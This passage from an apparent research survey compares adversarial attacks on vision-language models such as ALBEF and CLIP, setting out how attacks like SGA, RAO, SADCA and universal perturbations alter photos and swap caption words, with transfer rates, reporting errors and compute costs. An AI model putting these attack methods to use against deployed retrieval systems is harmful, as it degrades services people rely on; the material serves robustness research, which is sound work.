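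Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, also dropped the third stage and found much the same pattern at 8/255. They tested versions of the three attacks that also shuffle and rotate image blocks. In transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, dropping the stage raised the text-retrieval rate of the SGA version from 64.91% to 74.72% and that of the SA-AET version from 80.25% to 80.98%, but lowered that of the DRA version from 53.50% to 52.64%.

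Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker perturbation to the third stage. They found that SGA's third-stage examples are closer to the original input than its second-stage examples, with an average distance of 14.82 compared with 17.64. The third stage doesn't change the photo, so the difference must come from the captions. This fits the explanation above, since a caption chosen to be far from the altered photo is less likely to move away from the original pair.

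DeBias-Attack repeats the text step after each of its eight image updates, but always scores the candidates on the clean photo as well as the altered one. It reaches 70.06% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at 8/255, which is evidence against the idea that repeating the text attack is harmful in itself. Yu and colleagues tested the attack without text changes, but didn't compare repeated text steps with a single one, so it isn't clear whether the repetition helps.

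### Trying a replacement at every position

SimVLA still selects one position before evaluating any replacements. Shen and colleagues argue that the most important word may not be the best one to replace, because a less important word may have a more damaging substitute. Their attack, RAO, therefore tries substitutes at every position and compares the complete captions. HQA-VLAttack, by Liu and colleagues, does the same. Both attacks run only two stages, first text and then image.

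Both take their candidates from word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close together, and accept any word whose similarity to the original exceeds 0.4. They use BERT only for words missing from that vocabulary. HQA-VLAttack picks the caption least similar to the whole photo. RAO also cuts five crops from the photo, one at each corner and one in the centre, each half as wide and half as high as the original. It picks

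$$t'=\arg\min_{t'}\left[\cos\left(E_T(t'),E_I(v)\right)+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\left(E_T(t'),E_I(r_k)\right)\right],$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_5$ are the crops. The crops together count as much as the whole photo.

To continue the example, suppose every rule has the same four substitutes to choose from. The similarities are again invented:

| Substitution | Similarity to whole photo | Average similarity to crops | Sum |
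|---|---|---|---|
| dog → hound | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.73 |
| plays → performs | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.71 |
| ball → sphere | 0.94 | 0.72 | 1.66 |
| owner → proprietor | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.80 |

The old rule has already chosen "owner" and ends with a similarity of 0.97 to the whole photo. SimVLA has chosen "dog" and reaches 0.95. HQA-VLAttack compares all four captions and chooses "performs", at 0.91, even though masking "plays" had the smallest effect on the sentence. RAO chooses "sphere", which has the lowest sum. One crop might show little except the ball, and a caption without the word "ball" matches that crop badly even if it still fits the whole scene.

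In Shen and colleagues' ablation, with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, RAO's text attack alone broke 20.13% of TCL's text-retrieval queries with the crops and 18.65% without them. The difference is 14 queries, less than one unpaired standard error. The crops raised the attack's success rate on image retrieval by a similar amount, from 38.74% to 40.38%, so they may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

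The search over positions may well matter more than the crops. In Ren and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack broke only 9.69% of the same model's queries from the same surrogate, about half the rate of RAO's text attack without crops. But the two attacks also use different candidate lists and scores, and Shen and colleagues didn't test RAO with a single position chosen in advance.

Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the search. Their attack tries replacements for the three words that matter most to a language model, then changes only the one that does the most damage on the surrogate. In their SGA version, this raised the ALBEF-to-CLIP-ViT rate from 71.66% to 74.72%, a gain of 25 queries. The rate peaked at about three words and declined as they added more. They suggest that a wider search distorts the meaning too much. Another possible explanation is that a longer list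 gives the attack more chances to find a word that is damaging only on the surrogate. If so, RAO's search over every position would carry the same risk.

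## Transfer rates compared at equal perturbation budgets

Most of the recent attacks come out ahead in the papers that introduced them, often at different pixel budgets from one another. To rank them, one needs a table that holds the budget fixed. Shen and colleagues published one with their own attack, RAO. It covers nine attacks on Flickr30K, all limited to 2/255 per pixel value and one replaced word per caption. These are the black-box averages at R@1, in per cent:

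| Attack | From ALBEF | From TCL | From CLIP-ViT | From CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 28.00 | 31.38 | 23.29 | 23.17 |
| VLATTACK | 43.26 | 37.24 | 26.07 | 18.59 |
| SGA | 43.77 | 45.75 | 29.40 | 25.83 |
| DRA | 48.81 | 49.78 | 30.15 | 26.96 |
| SA-AET | 51.34 | 52.22 | 31.06 | 27.32 |
| SADCA | 55.59 | 55.75 | 46.72 | 32.35 |
| SimVLA | 61.98 | 61.18 | 41.79 | 40.97 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 65.01 | 60.71 | 47.84 | 42.71 |
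| RAO | 71.05 | 68.53 | 56.16 | 47.48 |

Each average covers six rates, one for text retrieval (TR) and one for image retrieval (IR) on each of three target models. The averages in earlier sections are lower because they covered only text retrieval.

RAO leads in every column and on all 24 rates behind the averages. Some of those leads are tiny. From CLIP-CNN to TCL in text retrieval, RAO breaks 250 queries and SimVLA breaks 246. With ALBEF as the surrogate, RAO's lead is mostly on the CLIP models. It beats the next best attack by about ten points on CLIP-ViT in text retrieval, but by less than two on TCL.

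The order below first place depends on the surrogate. SADCA beats SimVLA by five points when the surrogate is CLIP-ViT but trails it by almost nine when it is CLIP-CNN. HQA-VLAttack is second with three surrogates and third with TCL, where SimVLA leads it by only half a point, too little to be meaningful. SGA, DRA and SA-AET keep the same order with every surrogate, but the gains from one to the next are very small with CLIP surrogates. SA-AET improves on SGA by 7.6 points with ALBEF and by only 1.7 with CLIP-ViT.

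Shen and colleagues made both the table and the winning attack, which is a reason for some caution. SimVLA's rows match Ren and colleagues' own results to the last digit, so Shen and colleagues probably copied them. They don't state how many steps or what step size they used for SADCA. SADCA's default step size is 2/255, which equals the entire budget here, so a single step could move a pixel value from its original level to the limit. The table also omits several recent attacks, including LSSA, MAA, TTA and DeBias-Attack.

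The older results hold up fairly well. With ALBEF as the source model, Ren and colleagues' own tests give average transfer rates of 43.3% for SGA, 46.6% for DRA and 51.2% for SA-AET, all within about two points of the table. Co-Attack's results differ more, at 34.3% in their tests and 28.0% in the table.

Equal limits don't guarantee equally visible changes, because an attack may leave part of its budget unused. Ren and colleagues compared original and altered photos by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. SGA scored 0.988 and SimVLA 0.982, so SimVLA changes the photos slightly more. Ren and colleagues didn't measure RAO, which adds up many steps at once and may well push more pixel values to the limit.

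### White-box rates no longer separate the attacks

In Shen and colleagues' table, SGA breaks 97.72% of text-retrieval queries on ALBEF itself, and RAO breaks 99.69%. The gap is about two points, compared with 27 points between the two attacks' black-box averages.

An attack with a slightly lower white-box success rate can also transfer better. SimVLA succeeds on 94.79% of queries against ALBEF and SADCA on 99.27%, yet SimVLA's average black-box success rate is six points higher when the attacks are crafted on ALBEF.

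At larger pixel budgets, white-box success rates no longer distinguish the attacks. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, which introduced SADCA, reports tests of SGA, DRA and SA-AET at 8/255. All three break 99.90% of ALBEF's text-retrieval queries (958 of 959), but their black-box averages in text retrieval are 54.7%, 62.5% and 69.7%, respectively.

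R@10 is a stricter white-box test, but it doesn't predict transfer either. In Ren and colleagues' results, SGA breaks 91.90% of ALBEF's text-retrieval queries at R@10 and SimVLA breaks 83.10%, but on CLIP-ViT, SimVLA breaks twice as many as SGA.

### Which models transfer to which

RAO's text-retrieval rates show how much depends on the pair of models. The rows are surrogates and the columns are targets, in per cent:

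| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 99.69 | 74.71 | 62.33 | 67.18 |
| TCL | 69.13 | 100.00 | 61.84 | 66.41 |
| CLIP-ViT | 32.01 | 33.83 | 100.00 | 83.52 |
| CLIP-CNN | 25.23 | 26.34 | 68.96 | 100.00 |

Each target is most vulnerable to attacks computed on the model most closely related to it. Attacks from CLIP-ViT work far better on CLIP-CNN, which uses a convolutional image encoder, than attacks from ALBEF do, even though CLIP-ViT and ALBEF both use a ViT-B/16. The two CLIP models share their training method and data, which probably matter more than the design of the image encoder.

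A first-order approximation shows why related models should transfer well. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the attack's loss on the surrogate and on the target. If the attack moves the image a distance $r$ along $g_S$, the loss on the target rises by about

$$r\,\|g_T\|\cos(g_S,g_T).$$

More damage carries over when the surrogate's and target's gradients agree more closely. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine between these gradients with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate. For their perturbations made on nearly empty images, CLIP-ViT's gradients agreed better with CLIP-CNN's than with ALBEF's or TCL's, which fits how well these perturbations transferred to CLIP-CNN.

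In the table, RAO breaks 62.33% of queries from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, but only 32.01% in the opposite direction. Agreement between gradients can't explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. The difference must come from something else, such as how robust the target is. Suppose the cosine is 0.2 and both gradients and the distance $r$ have length 1. The loss on the target then rises by 0.2 in either direction. If the right caption leads by 0.1 on CLIP-ViT and by 0.3 on ALBEF, the attack succeeds only on CLIP-ViT.

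The caption attacks give some evidence that CLIP-ViT is easier to break than ALBEF, whichever model is used to choose the words. Ren and colleagues report that when BERT-Attack chooses its words using ALBEF, it breaks 11.57% of ALBEF's text-retrieval queries and 29.20% of CLIP-ViT's. When it chooses them using CLIP-ViT, it breaks 9.18% of ALBEF's queries and 28.34% of CLIP-ViT's. Image attacks with PGD show the same tendency, breaking 8.34% of CLIP-ViT's queries when crafted on ALBEF and 1.98% of ALBEF's when crafted on CLIP-ViT.

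A low transfer rate from CLIP to ALBEF doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP is a poor surrogate. Comparing surrogates on the same target is fairer. On TCL, RAO scores 74.71% from ALBEF and 33.83% from CLIP-ViT, so ALBEF is the better surrogate there. On CLIP-CNN, CLIP-ViT is better by 16 percentage points.

The pattern is similar for BLIP, which none of the four models closely resembles. Ren and colleagues found that SimVLA breaks 57.18% of BLIP's text-retrieval queries when the attack is built on ALBEF and 25.52% when it is built on CLIP-CNN. At this budget, an attacker who knows nothing about the target would do better to start from ALBEF or TCL, at least for the models tested so far.

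### MSCOCO and the top ten

Ren and colleagues also report results on MSCOCO and at R@10. The averages below use ALBEF as the surrogate and combine the six black-box rates as before, at 2/255 and in per cent:

| Attack | Flickr30K, R@1 | Flickr30K, R@10 | MSCOCO, R@1 | MSCOCO, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 32.0 | 11.3 | 53.1 | 28.8 |
| SGA | 43.3 | 17.8 | 62.2 | 37.3 |
| DRA | 46.6 | 19.2 | 63.9 | 39.5 |
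| SA-AET | 51.2 | 23.2 | 69.1 | 44.2 |
| SimVLA | 62.0 | 31.6 | 76.8 | 53.8 |

The attacks rank in the same order in every column, and SimVLA leads SA-AET by 8 to 11 points. SimVLA's advantage over these older attacks is therefore unlikely to be specific to Flickr30K or R@1.

All the rates are higher on MSCOCO, as its larger gallery would suggest. BERT-Attack breaks more than half of the queries there without changing the images, so most of SGA's 62.2% average on MSCOCO could come from changing one word per caption rather than from its image attack.

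The R@10 averages also include some very low rates. When transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF on Flickr30K, SimVLA pushes all five correct captions out of the top ten for 42 of 1,000 photos, and SGA does so for 13. Shen and colleagues report only R@1, so it isn't clear whether RAO does much better at R@10, the harder test.

### Two scores for the same attack

From ALBEF to TCL, SGA breaks 45.42% of text-retrieval queries in Lu and colleagues' paper, 45.84% in Ren and colleagues' and 46.01% in Shen and colleagues'. In SADCA's paper, it breaks 87.88%. The four most relevant comparisons all allow one replaced word, but their image settings differ:

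| Attack the paper introduced | Pixel budget | Step size | Image steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 8/255 in the main text, also 2/255 in the appendix | 2/255 and 0.5/255 | 10 |
| SADCA | 8/255 | 2/255 | 50 for SADCA, 10 for standard baselines |
| SimVLA | 2/255 in the main comparison | 0.5/255 | 10 |
| RAO | 2/255 | 0.5/255 | 10 for RAO, not stated for SADCA |

The pixel budget accounts for the difference in SGA's transfer rates. In the paper that introduced DRA, Gao and colleagues report 45.42% at 2/255 and 87.88% at 8/255. The larger budget helps less when the models are less alike. When SGA transfers from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, its rate rises only from 13.40% to 22.42%.

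Ren and colleagues varied the budget for SimVLA and kept the number of steps at ten. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the text-retrieval rates on Flickr30K are, in per cent:

| Pixel budget | TCL, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@1 | CLIP-CNN, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46.26 | 47.61 | 53.84 | 14.84 |
| 2/255 | 63.65 | 52.52 | 56.69 | 17.58 |
| 4/255 | 74.18 | 55.95 | 60.98 | 21.75 |
| 8/255 | 82.82 | 63.31 | 68.34 | 29.78 |
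| 16/255 | 91.04 | 72.15 | 76.20 | 41.67 |

Raising the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 8/255 adds 19 points to the transfer rate on TCL, slightly more than SimVLA's improvement over SGA at 2/255. Comparing a new attack at 8/255 with an old one at 2/255 could therefore make the larger budget look like a better method. On CLIP-ViT, the same increase adds 11 points at R@1, about half of SimVLA's lead over SGA there, and raises the R@10 rate by about two thirds.

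The word limit affects transfer at least as much as the pixel budget. When Ren and colleagues let SimVLA replace two words instead of one, with pixel changes still limited to 2/255, its transfer rate on CLIP-ViT rose from 52.52% to 69.33%. With five words it reached 93.87%. Allowing a second word raises the rate on CLIP-ViT more than quadrupling the pixel budget does, but it also lets the attack change the caption's meaning more.

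### SADCA at two budgets

SADCA's scores vary between papers much more than SGA's do. When transferred from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, SADCA succeeds on 87.07% of text-retrieval queries in its own paper but 26.90% in Shen and colleagues' table.

The budget is four times as large in SADCA's paper, but that may not explain a gap of 60 points. In Gao and colleagues' results for the same pair of models, SGA gains 9 points and DRA gains 15 when the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255. SADCA may benefit more from a larger budget than they do because it uses crops and mismatched captions. The number of steps could also matter.

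The supplement to SADCA's paper tests the effect of using 50 steps instead of 10. SGA's transfer rate from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF fell slightly, from 22.42% to 21.17%. But when SA-AET also used the image transformation SIA, the extra steps raised its rate from 54.54% to 79.04%. More steps seem to help when each uses a sufficiently different version of the photo; otherwise, they seem to make little difference or even lower the rate. SADCA varies its photos a lot, so it may depend heavily on its 50 steps. If Shen and colleagues ran it with only 10, their table understates the transfer rate it can reach at 2/255.

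The comparison in SADCA's paper shows the same issue from the other side. These black-box averages combine text and image retrieval on Flickr30K at 8/255. They come from the individual R@1 rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Steps | From ALBEF | From TCL | From CLIP-ViT | From CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 10 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 38.8 | 31.0 |
| DRA | 10 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 |
| SA-AET | 10 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 53.7 | 41.6 |
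| SGA with SIA | 50 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 36.2 |
| SA-AET with SIA | 50 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 85.6 | 56.0 |
| SADCA | 50 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 64.2 |

SADCA leads ordinary SA-AET by 16 points when the source model is ALBEF and by 37 when it is CLIP-ViT. When the paper gives SA-AET the same 50 steps and SIA, those leads shrink to less than four points and less than six. Comparing SADCA only with the ten-step attacks would therefore greatly overestimate what its contrastive objective adds.

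The best surrogate also changes with the setting. SADCA transfers best from CLIP-ViT in this table, but in Shen and colleagues' table at 2/255, it does nine points worse from CLIP-ViT than from ALBEF. The advice to start from ALBEF or TCL may therefore apply only to small budgets.

RAO's average transfer rate from ALBEF is 15 points higher than SADCA's at 2/255, but this doesn't show that RAO is stronger in general. Neither paper tests RAO at 8/255, the budget at which SADCA's strong results were reported. A fair comparison would run both attacks at several budgets, with the same number of gradient computations.

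### Differences that the pixel budget doesn't explain

Papers that state the same image settings can report different transfer rates. Two papers use a perturbation budget of 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255 and test attacks crafted on ALBEF against CLIP-ViT. Gao and colleagues report that SGA breaks 36.69% of text-retrieval queries and DRA breaks 46.26%, while Ren and colleagues report 42.94% and 44.79%. DRA's lead over SGA is therefore almost ten points in the first paper and less than two in the second.

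The difference for SGA is 51 queries. Sampling error can't explain it if both groups used the standard test photos. Variation between runs also seems too small to explain it, because SGA's rate on CLIP-ViT varied by only about a third of a point when Lu and colleagues repeated the attack at 2/255. Some other setting probably differed.

The groups may have attacked different checkpoints, meaning different sets of trained weights under the same model name. The main texts of all four papers name the architectures but not the checkpoints. The percentages are a clue, though, because each must correspond to a whole number of queries. On CLIP-ViT, RAO's 62.33% is 508 out of 815 queries, SADCA's 81.10% is 661, DRA's 46.26% is 377, and SimVLA's 52.52% is 428.

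The results for the other three targets fit the totals found earlier, 959 for ALBEF, 949 for TCL and 783 for CLIP-CNN. Different checkpoints would be very unlikely to answer exactly the same numbers of queries correctly in four papers, so the groups most likely attacked the same models. Checkpoints therefore probably don't explain the large differences.

The totals for ALBEF and TCL are also higher than expected for models that were not fine-tuned on Flickr30K. Yang and colleagues' results for such models correspond to 905 and 930 correct queries. The attacked versions were probably fine-tuned on Flickr30K, while there is no sign of this in CLIP-ViT's total of 815. If so, some of the asymmetry between CLIP and the fused models may come from fine-tuning rather than architecture.

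Resizing is harder to check because the four main texts don't describe how the groups converted altered photos from CLIP's image size to the larger sizes that ALBEF and TCL use, or the reverse. A conversion that smooths the pixels could weaken an attack. But it would probably weaken both SGA and DRA, whereas Ren and colleagues report stronger results for SGA and slightly weaker results for DRA than Gao and colleagues do. Resizing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences.

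### Copied and misplaced rows

Agreement between papers is weaker evidence when one group has copied another's results. Gao and colleagues' R@1 rates for SGA at 2/255 match Lu and colleagues' digit for digit. The PGD and BERT-Attack rates from ALBEF in Liu and colleagues' paper on HQA-VLAttack also match Lu and colleagues' rates. Copying avoids unnecessary work and is fine when the settings agree, but three papers that give 45.42% may all be reporting the same experiment.

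Copying also introduces mistakes. Shen and colleagues list Co-Attack at 28.59% for text retrieval and 40.34% for image retrieval from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, and give the same pair for the opposite direction. The 28.59% fits CLIP-ViT as the target (233 out of 815) but not CLIP-CNN, since no whole number out of 783 gives it. Some of Co-Attack's other rates don't fit whole numbers either, perhaps because they average several runs, so the mismatch only hints at an error. Lu and colleagues found 32.52% and 41.82% from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN. Using their figures would raise Co-Attack's average from 23.3% to 24.2%.

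Several other entries in the same table look wrong:

- From TCL to ALBEF, Co-Attack's image-retrieval rate is 20.90%, below its text-retrieval rate of 22.89%. Lu and colleagues report 40.04% for image retrieval, which would raise the average from TCL to about 34.6%.
- From TCL to CLIP-ViT, VLATTACK scores 36.44% in text retrieval and only 21.20% in image retrieval. From ALBEF, its image-retrieval rate on the same target is 45.78%. A similar rate here would raise its average from TCL by about four points.
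- From CLIP-CNN to ALBEF, VLATTACK breaks 3.86% of text-retrieval queries, although BERT-Attack alone breaks 9.38% in Ren and colleagues' tests. VLATTACK changes words as well as pixels, so the altered captions may be missing from this result.

None of these corrections would move an attack into the top four. They do make Co-Attack and VLATTACK unreliable baselines in this table.

The MSCOCO table in SADCA's supplement has a clearer error. All eight rates in its row for Co-Attack from TCL match the Flickr30K row in Gao and colleagues' paper. The correct MSCOCO rates from TCL appear in the row for ALBEF, with the ALBEF and TCL columns swapped. Going by Gao and colleagues' MSCOCO results, Co-Attack's average in text retrieval should be 59.1% from TCL, not the supplement's 38.85%, and 53.4% from ALBEF, not 59.06%.

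Gao and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. BERT-Attack doesn't change the pixels, so its rates shouldn't depend on the pixel budget. Yet for transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, their MSCOCO table lists its rate as 44.94% at 2/255 and 29.33% at 8/255, the latter being the same as its Flickr30K rate. With the rate from the 8/255 table, SGA's pixel changes appear to add 34 points to a text-only attack on MSCOCO, rather than the 19 they add with the rate from the 2/255 table.

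Some errors are easy to spot because an attack's success rate can hardly be much higher at R@5 than at R@1. SADCA's supplement lists text-retrieval rates for 50-step SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT of 4.36% at R@1 and 15.47% at R@5. The first number is probably 34.36%, which is 280 out of 815. In the row for DRA from CLIP-CNN, the R@5 rates for the two CLIP models are swapped, so DRA appears to succeed on 99.47% of CLIP-ViT's queries at R@5 but only 48.47% at R@1.

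## Running time, memory and reusable perturbations

RAO has the highest transfer rates at a budget of 2/255, but it needs several times as much computation per photo as SGA. The extra computation matters a great deal to someone who wants to alter a million photos, or to alter each one as soon as a camera takes it, though it hardly matters for a test set of 1,000 photos.

### Counting passes through the encoder

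Most of an attack's computation goes into running the image encoder. A forward pass turns an image into an embedding, and a gradient pass adds a backward pass through the network. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, because the attack needs gradients for the pixels but not for the model's weights. One gradient pass therefore counts as two forward passes here. Extra captions add almost no computation to the image stage, since the attack can embed them once and reuse the embeddings at every step.

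SGA takes ten steps and measures a gradient on five sizes of the photo at each, which makes 50 gradient passes.

DRA's first step is the same as SGA's and takes five gradient passes. Each of the other nine steps computes a gradient at each of five sampled points, runs a forward pass on each of the five trial results, and then computes five more gradients on resized copies of the best result. The total is 95 gradient passes and 45 forward passes.

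At each step, RAO runs a forward pass for each of its ten candidates, then computes up to eleven gradients. Over ten steps, that makes 100 forward passes and up to 110 gradient passes. These counts assume one transformed copy per measurement, because Shen and colleagues list several random transformations but don't say how many copies each measurement uses.

| Per photo | SGA | DRA | RAO, one copy |
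|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes | 50 | 95 | 110 |
| Forward passes alone | – | 45 | 100 |
| Total, in forward passes | 100 | 235 | 320 |

With five transformed copies per measurement, RAO's total would be 1,600, or 16 times SGA's.

SGA's text search runs the text encoder 230 times per photo, but each run is small. As counted earlier, replacing one word in a twelve-word caption takes 23 runs of the text encoder and one of BERT, and SGA does this for five captions in two stages. ALBEF's image encoder sends 576 patches through twelve layers, while its text encoder sends a dozen words through six. Measured by the number of patches or words times the number of layers, 96 text runs equal one forward pass on an image, and all 230 equal between two and three.

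RAO's text search is larger because it tries substitutes at every position. If each of twelve words had 20 substitutes, it would compare 240 versions of a caption, or 1,200 for the five captions of one photo. That is still only about 13 image passes by the same measure. Comparing the versions with the whole photo and its five crops adds six more passes.

### Measured time and memory

Ren and colleagues timed four attacks on the whole Flickr30K test set, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The black-box averages are theirs too, at 2/255, and combine text and image retrieval at R@1. The last column divides each attack's gain over SGA by the extra hours it takes:

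| Attack | Time (s) | Peak memory (MiB) | Black-box average (%) | Points gained per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 3,213 | 7,180 | 43.3 | – |
| DRA | 6,238 | 7,292 | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| SA-AET | 8,040 | 9,737 | 51.2 | 5.9 |
| SimVLA | 2,873 | 4,504 | 62.0 | faster than SGA |

SGA takes 3.2 seconds to attack a photo and its five captions. DRA takes 1.9 times as long, somewhat less than the 2.35 times expected from the pass count. DRA uses almost the same amount of memory as SGA, probably because peak memory depends on how many images the encoder processes at once, and DRA can process its samples one after another.

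It isn't clear which GPU the 8,040 seconds was measured on. Ren and colleagues ran SA-AET on an L40S with 48 GB of memory and everything else on an RTX 3090 with 24 GB, but they don't identify the card in their timing table. They also give a batch size of 1 in the table but 2 in their settings. If only SA-AET was timed on the newer L40S, the table may understate its running time relative to the other methods.

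A second set of timings suggests that the GPU made little difference. The supplement to *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* also reports timings for SGA and SA-AET from ALBEF on Flickr30K. SA-AET took 2.55 times as long as SGA there, and 2.50 times as long in Ren and colleagues' table. A much faster GPU for SA-AET alone should have lowered the ratio in Ren and colleagues' table. This assumes that the supplement's timings all came from one type of GPU, which isn't stated there.

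Ren and colleagues say that SimVLA takes 35.73% as long as the best earlier attack, SA-AET, which is the slowest in the table. SimVLA takes 11% less time than SGA. Much of this saving probably comes from measuring gradients on four noisy copies per step instead of five resized ones, which cuts the gradient passes from 50 to 40.

Deleting SGA's third stage cuts its running time by only 5.6%, from 3,213 to 3,034 seconds. The same deletion saves 225 seconds for DRA and 285 for SA-AET, less than 4% each. The stronger reason to delete the stage is that SGA then transfers better to CLIP.

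The 179 seconds also show how long the text search takes in practice. If the first stage takes about as long as the third, the two together account for 11% of SGA's time, several times the share that the pass count suggests. Running BERT takes some of that time, and small text inputs probably leave much of the GPU idle. RAO's longer search could therefore take noticeable time, even though it requires only modest computation.

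### What fifty steps buy

The supplement's timings need a separate table because it uses a pixel budget of 8/255 and runs some attacks for 50 steps. LI marks versions of older attacks that run for 50 steps instead of 10. The supplement doesn't define the abbreviation, but it probably refers to the larger number of iterations. SIA stands for Structure Invariant Attack, which transforms the image block by block.

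| Attack | Time (h) | Memory (GB) | Black-box average, TR (%) | Black-box average, IR (%) | Points gained per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 0.83 | 10.5 | 54.72 | 61.54 | – |
| DRA | 1.57 | 10.6 | 62.46 | 69.06 | 10.3 |
| SA-AET | 2.12 | 10.5 | 69.74 | 75.17 | 11.1 |
| SGA(LI)+SIA | 3.95 | 13.0 | 67.99 | 72.07 | 3.8 |
| SADCA | 4.40 | 13.3 | 88.35 | 88.92 | 8.5 |
| SA-AET(LI)+SIA | 11.08 | 13.5 | 83.85 | 86.12 | 2.6 |

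The last column again compares each attack with SGA, using the mean of the TR and IR averages.

Running time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 50 and adding SIA makes SGA 4.8 times slower and SA-AET 5.2 times slower. SADCA is also slow because it uses 50 steps. Each step takes about 0.09 hours for the whole test set, only slightly longer than a step of SGA.

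According to the supplement, SADCA offers the best balance of compute and performance. DRA and SA-AET both gain more points per added hour, but this measure favours fast attacks, since the first points are easier to gain than the last ones and no success rate can exceed 100%. Moving from SA-AET to SADCA still gains 16 points in another 2.3 hours, or about seven points per hour. SA-AET(LI)+SIA is a poor choice on any measure, because SADCA transfers better in less than half the time. SGA(LI)+SIA is slower than ordinary SA-AET and transfers less well.

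Shen and colleagues don't report RAO's running time, memory use or GPU in the paper or its appendix, but the pass counts allow a rough estimate of running time. Without its two text stages, SGA takes about 2,855 seconds for 100 forward passes per photo. At that speed, RAO's image attack would take two and a half hours with one transformed copy per measurement and almost 13 hours with five. Both figures are probably a little high, since the same calculation overestimates DRA's time by about a sixth.

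RAO's average from ALBEF is nine points higher than that of SimVLA, which takes 0.8 hours. The extra time would therefore add about five points per hour in the first case and less than one in the second. SimVLA looks like the better choice at 2/255 unless the last few points matter more than the extra computing time.

### One perturbation for every photo

At SGA's speed, altering a million photos would keep one GPU busy for 37 days. SADCA would need half a year. A universal perturbation avoids this by using the same pixel changes on every photo. The attacker computes a single pattern $\delta$ on a set of training photos $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

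$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+\delta).$$

The condition under the maximum limits the change to each pixel value to the budget $\epsilon$. Attacking a new photo then only requires adding the pattern and clipping any value outside the valid range, which takes almost no time. Unlike SGA, this doesn't require captions for the new photo.

The drawback of a universal pattern is that it can't be tailored to each photo. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 3 at some pixel value in one photo and −1 at the same place in another. Separate attacks raise the value in the first photo and lower it in the second, which increases the loss by $3\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. A universal pattern that raises the value in both photos increases the loss by $3\epsilon$ in the first but reduces it by $\epsilon$ in the second, so the total gain falls from $4\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$.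 The attacker would need twice the budget to recover the difference.

The main universal attacks on these models use a budget of 12/255, six times the usual limit for attacks on single photos.

### ETU and its mixed photos

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU, which changes only images. It pushes each altered photo away from the clean photo and its caption. It also cuts random regions out of the universal perturbation, enlarges each to the full image size, and applies the same push. Each part of the perturbation must therefore have some adversarial effect by itself, which should make the attack depend less on particular combinations of pixel changes.

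ETU's augmentation, ScMix, enlarges two random crops of one photo, blends them, and mixes in a little of a different photo. For example, if a pixel value is 100 in the first crop and 200 in the second, blending them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 140. ScMix then combines 80% of that value with 20% of the other photo's. If the other photo's value is 40, the result is 120.

Enlarging regions of the pattern and using ScMix work much better together than separately. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, a plain universal attack broke 35.89% of CLIP-CNN's text-retrieval queries on Flickr30K. Enlarging regions raised this to 37.29%, and using ScMix with the whole pattern raised it to 41.51%. Using both raised it to 52.49%. On ALBEF, the complete method reached only 13.14%.

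Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the pattern on the same test photos, which could have inflated these results. But the pattern also works on photos it wasn't trained on. When they applied the pattern trained on Flickr30K to MSCOCO, it caused failures in 93.55% of CLIP-ViT's text-retrieval queries and 72.01% of CLIP-CNN's.

### C-PGC's generator

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, train a neural network to generate the perturbation. Their method, C-PGC, feeds this generator a small block of fixed random noise, which it turns into an image-sized perturbation. During training, the generator also receives the average embedding of the current photo's captions. The final perturbation is universal, so the attacker presumably runs the trained generator once and stores the output.

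C-PGC's main loss is contrastive. From a random batch, C-PGC picks the photo whose captions are furthest from the clean photo and uses those as the wrong captions. A second loss term moves the altered photo away from the clean one.

A second generator produces a universal word in much the same way. This word replaces whichever word BERT-Attack's masking rule picks. In one example from Fang and colleagues, the universal word is "luckily", so the altered caption has a mountain climber who "luckily safely lands in the water". For a twelve-word caption, finding the position takes 13 runs of the text encoder, and the attack doesn't search over replacements.

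Fang and colleagues compared C-PGC with ETU at 12/255. These are the text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, in per cent, with the black-box averages worked out from them:

| Surrogate | Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ETU | 78.01 | 29.92 | 23.77 | 33.55 | 29.1 |
| ALBEF | C-PGC | 90.13 | 62.11 | 43.10 | 54.40 | 53.2 |
| CLIP-ViT | ETU | 14.80 | 21.22 | 84.14 | 57.51 | 31.2 |
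| CLIP-ViT | C-PGC | 23.23 | 25.05 | 88.92 | 66.06 | 38.1 |

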